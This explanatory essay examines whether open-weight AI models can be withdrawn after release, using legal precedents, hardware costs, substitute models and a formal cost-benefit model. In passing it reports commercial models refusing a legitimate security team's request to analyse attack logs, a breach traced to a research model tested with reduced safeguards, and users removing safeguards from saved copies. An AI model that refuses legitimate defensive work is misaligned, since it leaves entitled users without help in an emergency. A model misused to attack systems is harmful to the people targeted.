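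Applying export controls to open models in general would create a different problem, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. According to a separate analysis in Just Security, this would destroy "the core of open access", and the controls would do little about misuse inside the US. Losing open access might be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but for most models it clearly isn't.

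By October 2026, the Trump administration had an unpublished framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. It was unclear to the public which models it covered. A government that can object before a model is released has much less need to recall it, but while the rules remain secret, outsiders can't judge whether this framework would stop a dangerous open-weight release.

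### California's vetoed shutdown duty

Legislators can also require developers to prepare for a withdrawal. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down promptly and completely.

Under the bill, a full shutdown meant ending the training of the model and the operation of any copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. If Meta had released a covered model, it would have needed a way to shut the model down on its own servers but not on other people's computers. This limit made it possible for open-weight developers to comply, but it also meant that the bill offered no way to recall their models. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, which is the same worry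 that O'Brien and colleagues have about industries that depend on a model.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. Disclosure is a weaker requirement, though it would tell customers and officials which developers had no way to shut down such a model.

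### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies destroy models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about this and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the photos along with the models and algorithms it had built from them. The company formerly called Weight Watchers accepted a similar order in 2022 over children's data.

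These orders penalize companies for how they obtained data, so they would not normally apply to a model that was trained lawfully and later turned out to be dangerous. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to that situation. Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

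The FTC acts under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice can be unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The ban might cover a chatbot that gave lethal medical advice. It applies less naturally to a model that helps a terrorist, because the victims may have no connection to the developer's business.

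Everalbum could comply because it held the models itself. If it had published the weights, copies that others had downloaded would have remained after the company deleted its own. Deleting the developer's copy of a dangerous open-weight model could even be counterproductive, since the developer needs a copy to study the danger and test repairs. An order to stop distributing the model would make more sense than an order to delete it.

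### What product recalls can do

Recalls of physical products similarly depend on owners' cooperation. In the US, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a manufacturer to stop selling a hazardous product, warn the public, and offer a repair, replacement or refund. Carmakers must likewise notify owners of safety defects and fix them for free. Neither regulators nor manufacturers can generally force owners to take part, and many people never bring their cars in.

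Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 shows what a recall can achieve under good conditions. Samsung recalled about 1.9 million of the phones in the US in 2016 after batteries caught fire. By early December, owners had returned more than 93%, which left up to 133,000 in use. Samsung then sent out a software update that stopped the remaining phones from charging. Verizon at first refused to distribute the update because customers without another phone might be unable to call for help in an emergency.

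An open-weight developer has none of Samsung's main advantages. It can't refund a free download, send an update that disables the model, or stop a user who deletes one copy from keeping another. Phone owners also had a reason to cooperate, since the phone might burn them. A hospital whose model gives bad drug advice has a similar reason, but someone who wants to write malware does not.

Still, one part of recall law would be useful for models. US law prohibits selling a product that is under a mandatory recall, even second-hand. A similar rule for AI would bar anyone from re-uploading a recalled model or selling access to it, whatever its license allowed. When Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, the Apache license allowed OctoAI to keep hosting it, which such a rule would have prohibited.

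Governments could go further and make it a crime to keep a copy. In February 2025, the UK government proposed this for AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a prison sentence of up to five years for possession. It would be much harder to justify prison for keeping a coding model that is good at finding security flaws, because thousands of programmers may have downloaded it for ordinary work. The police would also have to find the copies, including those on offline computers.

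## Does withdrawing a model reduce harm once copies and substitutes exist?

Withdrawing a model can still reduce harm after copies have spread, because many people use a model through a company that would probably stop offering it. Withdrawal works best when the model endangers its own users, or when it needs so much hardware that few people can run it themselves. It does little against skilled attackers, who can keep a copy or switch to another model. It also takes a useful tool away from people who have done nothing wrong, so it can do more harm than good. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for a withdrawn open-weight model, so arguments for and against withdrawal rely on indirect evidence.

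### Who would stop using the model?

As with product recalls, people have the most reason to give up a withdrawn model if it puts them at risk. A casual scammer may switch to whatever model is easiest to find, while a professional criminal group will probably keep its copy.

Suppose a withdrawal stops 90% of ordinary users, 30% of casual abusers and none of the professionals. If all the harm came from bad advice to ordinary users, harm would fall by 90%. If casual abusers and professionals each caused half the harm, it would fall by only 15%. These percentages are invented, but the same withdrawal could clearly work well against one danger and poorly against another.

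Companies that host models are more likely than anonymous users to comply with a withdrawal, since they have contracts and a reputation to protect. Amazon cut off Fable 5 within hours in June, although a government order prompted the request. OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, but nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. A host that ignored clear evidence of a serious danger would take a much bigger legal and commercial risk.

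A withdrawn model may also become harder to run over time. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that Kimi K3's unusual design broke most of the assumptions in the software that runs such models. The software's programmers worked with Moonshot AI and Nvidia to have support ready on release day. If they stopped maintaining it after a withdrawal, businesses using the model would stop getting bug fixes and gradually lose compatibility with new chips. But someone who had saved the weights and a working version of the software could keep running the model as before.

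Removing the official page makes a model harder to discover, but news of a popular model spreads quickly. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 collected over 4,000 likes on Hugging Face in 30 minutes, and that the company's chief executive called it the platform's fastest-growing release so far. A takedown a week later would have hidden the model from some newcomers, but those most interested would already have known about it.

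### Who could still run Kimi K3 after a takedown?

Willison reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and that its files take up 1.56 terabytes. They would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in about three and a half hours. Keeping a copy is therefore easy, though running the model is much harder.

The model consists largely of 896 "experts", specialized sections of the network, and uses only 16 of them at each step, plus two that are always active. This reduces computation, but the machine must still hold all of them in fast memory to answer at a reasonable speed. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, the chips used in data centers to run AI models. 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that this hardware costs about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million. The chips would draw nearly 45 kilowatts,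 far more than an ordinary home can supply.

K3 can run on less. The chip-rental company Vast.ai says that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips is enough, and 张 puts the minimum cost at 2 million yuan, or about $280,000. Renting the server at an assumed $6 per chip per hour would cost $1,152 a day, which a university department or a criminal group could afford.

Home computers are not a realistic alternative. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026), in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用*, calculates that it would take at least 25 well-equipped Mac minis just to hold the weights, and the connections between them would be too slow for the model to work well. Other models need far less, including the two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss described by Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*:

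| Model | Hardware needed | Who could easily run a saved copy |
|---|---|---|
| Small versions of DeepSeek R1 | One Mac mini | Many hobbyists |
| gpt-oss, smaller version | 16 GB of memory | Owners of a good laptop |
| gpt-oss, larger version | One 80 GB chip | Small businesses, and anyone who rents a chip |
| Kimi K3 | Eight of the newest chips, with 64 or more recommended | Hosting companies, large organizations, and people who can rent and set up a server |

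If Moonshot AI withdrew K3, the hosting companies would therefore matter most. Seven of them were already offering the model through OpenRouter when Willison wrote about the release. Moonshot AI depends on such companies to reach users because it doesn't have enough computers of its own. It stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says in the same article that publishing the weights lets the company use computing capacity that others have paid for.

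If all the hosts stopped offering K3, a casual user would have to find a copy, rent a server and set up the software, which most wouldn't bother to do. Chip-rental companies could make this harder still by banning the model from their machines, but they would have to monitor what customers run, and many customers would object. Doing without a host will also get easier as chips improve, or sooner if someone trains a smaller model on K3's answers.

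### How soon do substitutes arrive?

Withdrawal does less good if people can switch to a similar model. In the week of the Fable 5 shutdown, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7-Code, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, accepts that cutting off a model can buy time but objects that "friction is not safety".

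GLM-5.2 wasn't a full replacement for Fable 5, although SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) described it as reaching Fable 5's capabilities. In the scores that Moonshot AI published with Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 trailed Fable 5 by 82.7 to 88 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and by 13 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, which tests long programming projects. Someone who switched to GLM-5.2 would have lost little on simple tasks but a lot on a long and difficult project. Krikorian also acknowledges that the new releases didn't prove parity with Mythos.

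The best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models did three to four months earlier, according to two estimates. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated a lag of about three months from overall test scores. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own combined index.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October 2026. Commey reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months in 2025.

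The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Developers can tune models to public tests, deliberately or not, so overall scores may make open-weight models look more capable than they are.

The lag between hosted and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long permanently withdrawing a hosted model could delay access to similar abilities. Fable 5 came out in June, so if Anthropic had never restored it, a lag of six to seven months would mean an open-weight model with similar hacking ability arriving around December or January. Half a year helps if defenders use it to fix software, but it helps much less against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

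The closest substitutes for an open-weight model are usually other open-weight models, which may arrive faster. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Kimi K3's weights in late July, and GLM-5.3's weights in late August. A developer that withdrew one of these models might have had only a month or so before a rival replaced it.

A model can still be unusually good at one dangerous task, as GLM-5.3 was at exploiting software flaws. It had a 12% success rate against known browser vulnerabilities in Anthropic's September tests, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt on a flaw had an independent 12% chance of success, an attacker would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

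GLM-5.3 could also exploit the delay between programmers publishing a security fix and users receiving it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

Withdrawing GLM-5.3 in its first days might have prevented some harm, because attackers without a copy would have had to use a weaker model until another developer caught up. But anyone who had already saved a copy could still have removed its safeguards and had a capable model that would comply with harmful requests.

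Substitutes may also be cheaper than the withdrawn model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the cost of a long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates apply each model's advertised prices to the same amount of text, so they don't show what a successful attack would cost with each model.

### What do defenders lose?

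Defenders can lose a model's help when they need it, as in Hugging Face's July 2026 breach. Commercial models refused to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events because it contained real attack commands and malicious code, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. It ran GLM-5.2 on machines it controlled, which kept the evidence inside the company. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

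The commercial models were still available, so this is evidence about the harm from refusals more than from withdrawal. But either can leave a defender who depends on a hosted model without help in the middle of an emergency. Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how often commercial models refuse such work or how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models.

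Hugging Face is also one of the first companies a developer would ask to remove dangerous weights. Suppose Z.ai had withdrawn GLM-5.2 just before the attack because of its hacking ability and asked everyone to delete their copies. If Hugging Face had complied, it would have lost the model it was about to need. The withdrawal would not have affected the attacker, which was using a different model.

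The June shutdown took tools from defenders more directly. Krikorian says that in a single release the Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but only 97 of the flaws, about 6%, had patches.

Krikorian uses these figures to argue that the shutdown was reckless, but they are also some evidence that such a short shutdown did limited damage. Maintainers still had about 1,500 known flaws to fix, so they could probably manage for three weeks without a tool for finding more. Losing a model that helped them write and check the fixes would have done more damage.

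The power to revoke a model creates a risk for customers even if it is never used, because they have to trust whoever holds it. The US government doesn't accept this risk for its most important systems. Under a June 2026 national security memorandum, agencies are to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing those systems.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

The release of Kimi K3 started a public argument over these costs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the model shocked Silicon Valley because it nearly matched the best American systems. There were also reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

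On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter in response. By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights spread the economic benefits of AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They accept that the developer loses control after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They also warn that a few closed providers would become single points of failure.

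Critics accused Anthropic, which hadn't signed, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worried that released weights "cannot be withdrawn" and are very difficult to safeguard or monitor. He argued that banning American companies from using open-weight models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

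Amodei's point about bad actors also applies to withdrawal. The companies a developer can most easily persuade to stop are mostly not the ones people worry about. They matter mainly because they may be hosting the model for a dangerous user without knowing it.

The two sides agreed that nobody can recall published weights, and neither wanted a ban. They disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it was at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while defenses would take years. The signatories' argument is stronger for software, because a programmer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone. Withdrawing a model that is good at hacking could therefore leave defenders worse off, but they would lose less if the model were good at designing pathogens.

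Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, many other signatories host such models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

In biology, the possible harm is so large that even a weak measure could be worthwhile. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic. The essay stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, but if it is right, a withdrawal that prevented just 5% of the harm would save an average of 5,000 lives a year.

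The essay still concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers need the weights to study how to keep much more powerful AI under human control. Even a reader who accepts this reasoning could doubt the value of withdrawing a model later. Withdrawal would reduce the research benefit faster than the danger, because researchers would probably delete their copies when asked and terrorists would not.

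*Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the website software Drupal, proposes two conditions for blocking a model's release. There should be clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country or website. The test is meant for decisions before release. It is harder to pass afterwards because the model is then one of the tools people already have.

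### A mathematical model of withholding weights

Commey analyzes more formally who gains and who loses when a developer withholds a model, comparing four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it immediately with minimal restrictions.

Withdrawing a model affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal a model, distill it or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public. Defenders are scattered across many organizations, some with few resources.

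If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one stays constant, at a rate *λ* per year, so the average wait is 1/*λ*. The example uses a rate of 0.95 for adversaries, or about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, or about 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

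e^(−*λt*).

After one year, the chance of still lacking a substitute is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Publishing the weights gives both groups the model at once, so it is more likely to give defenders a capability they would otherwise lack. If adversaries find substitutes faster and the model is equally useful to both groups, withholding it holds back defenders more than adversaries.

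But this doesn't prove that publishing is better. Opportunistic attackers have few other options, so they gain nearly the full benefit of the model. Commey also subtracts a one-time penalty for publishing something that nobody can recall.

With the example values, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publish with safeguards. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second. Controlled access ranks third, and publishing with minimal restrictions ranks fourth.

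A head start works only if the selected defenders can put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. For a head start of *τ* years, the chance of this is

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *μ* is the defenders' speed and *λ* is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's value of 2.5 for *μ*, the chance is about 72% for a head start of 1.72 years. For a two-week hold like the one for GLM-5.3, it is only 9%.

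Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of input values. Publication with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. With wider ranges, controlled access did best in 32.3% of combinations and publication with safeguards in 33.4%. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the results can show which facts matter but can't establish which policy is right.

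### Does the result apply to withdrawal?

The result doesn't carry over directly to withdrawal, because adversaries who would have needed a substitute before release can save the model itself afterwards. Withdrawal doesn't delay anyone who already has a copy, and it can't undo the harm caused by publishing the model.

Commey comes closest to this question when discussing a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. In that case, restricting the model hurts defenders without weakening the state. The restriction is justified only if the other misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

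We can adapt this to a model that is already public. Let *m* be the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse and *B* the yearly benefit from legitimate use, including defense. If withdrawal stops a share *x* of the misuse and a share *y* of the legitimate use, it does more good than harm when

*x* × *m* > *y* × *B*.

Under the invented figures used earlier, withdrawal stops 30% of the misuse and 90% of the legitimate use, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from misuse is more than three times the benefit of legitimate use. In Commey's example, the harm and benefit are roughly equal even before counting the benefit to defense, so withdrawal would be a mistake. But a developer would normally consider withdrawal only after learning that a model was much more dangerous than expected. A model that could help start a pandemic might easily pass this test.

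When similar models are available, withdrawing one does little harm to the companies using it but also barely hinders abusers, because both can switch. Commey assumes that opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the same ability. That is reasonable for a closed model that is ahead of its rivals, but not for an open-weight model whose re-uploads and competitors are easy to find. Withdrawal would stop more misuse if the model were very large, the hosts cooperated and nothing comparable were available.

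Commey's analysis applies more directly to hosted models, since users have no copies to keep. But Commey studied controlled access, under which selected defenders can still use the model, whereas the June shutdown cut off everyone, including the security teams that were using Mythos 5. Returning Mythos 5 to listed organizations two weeks later brought the situation much closer to controlled access.
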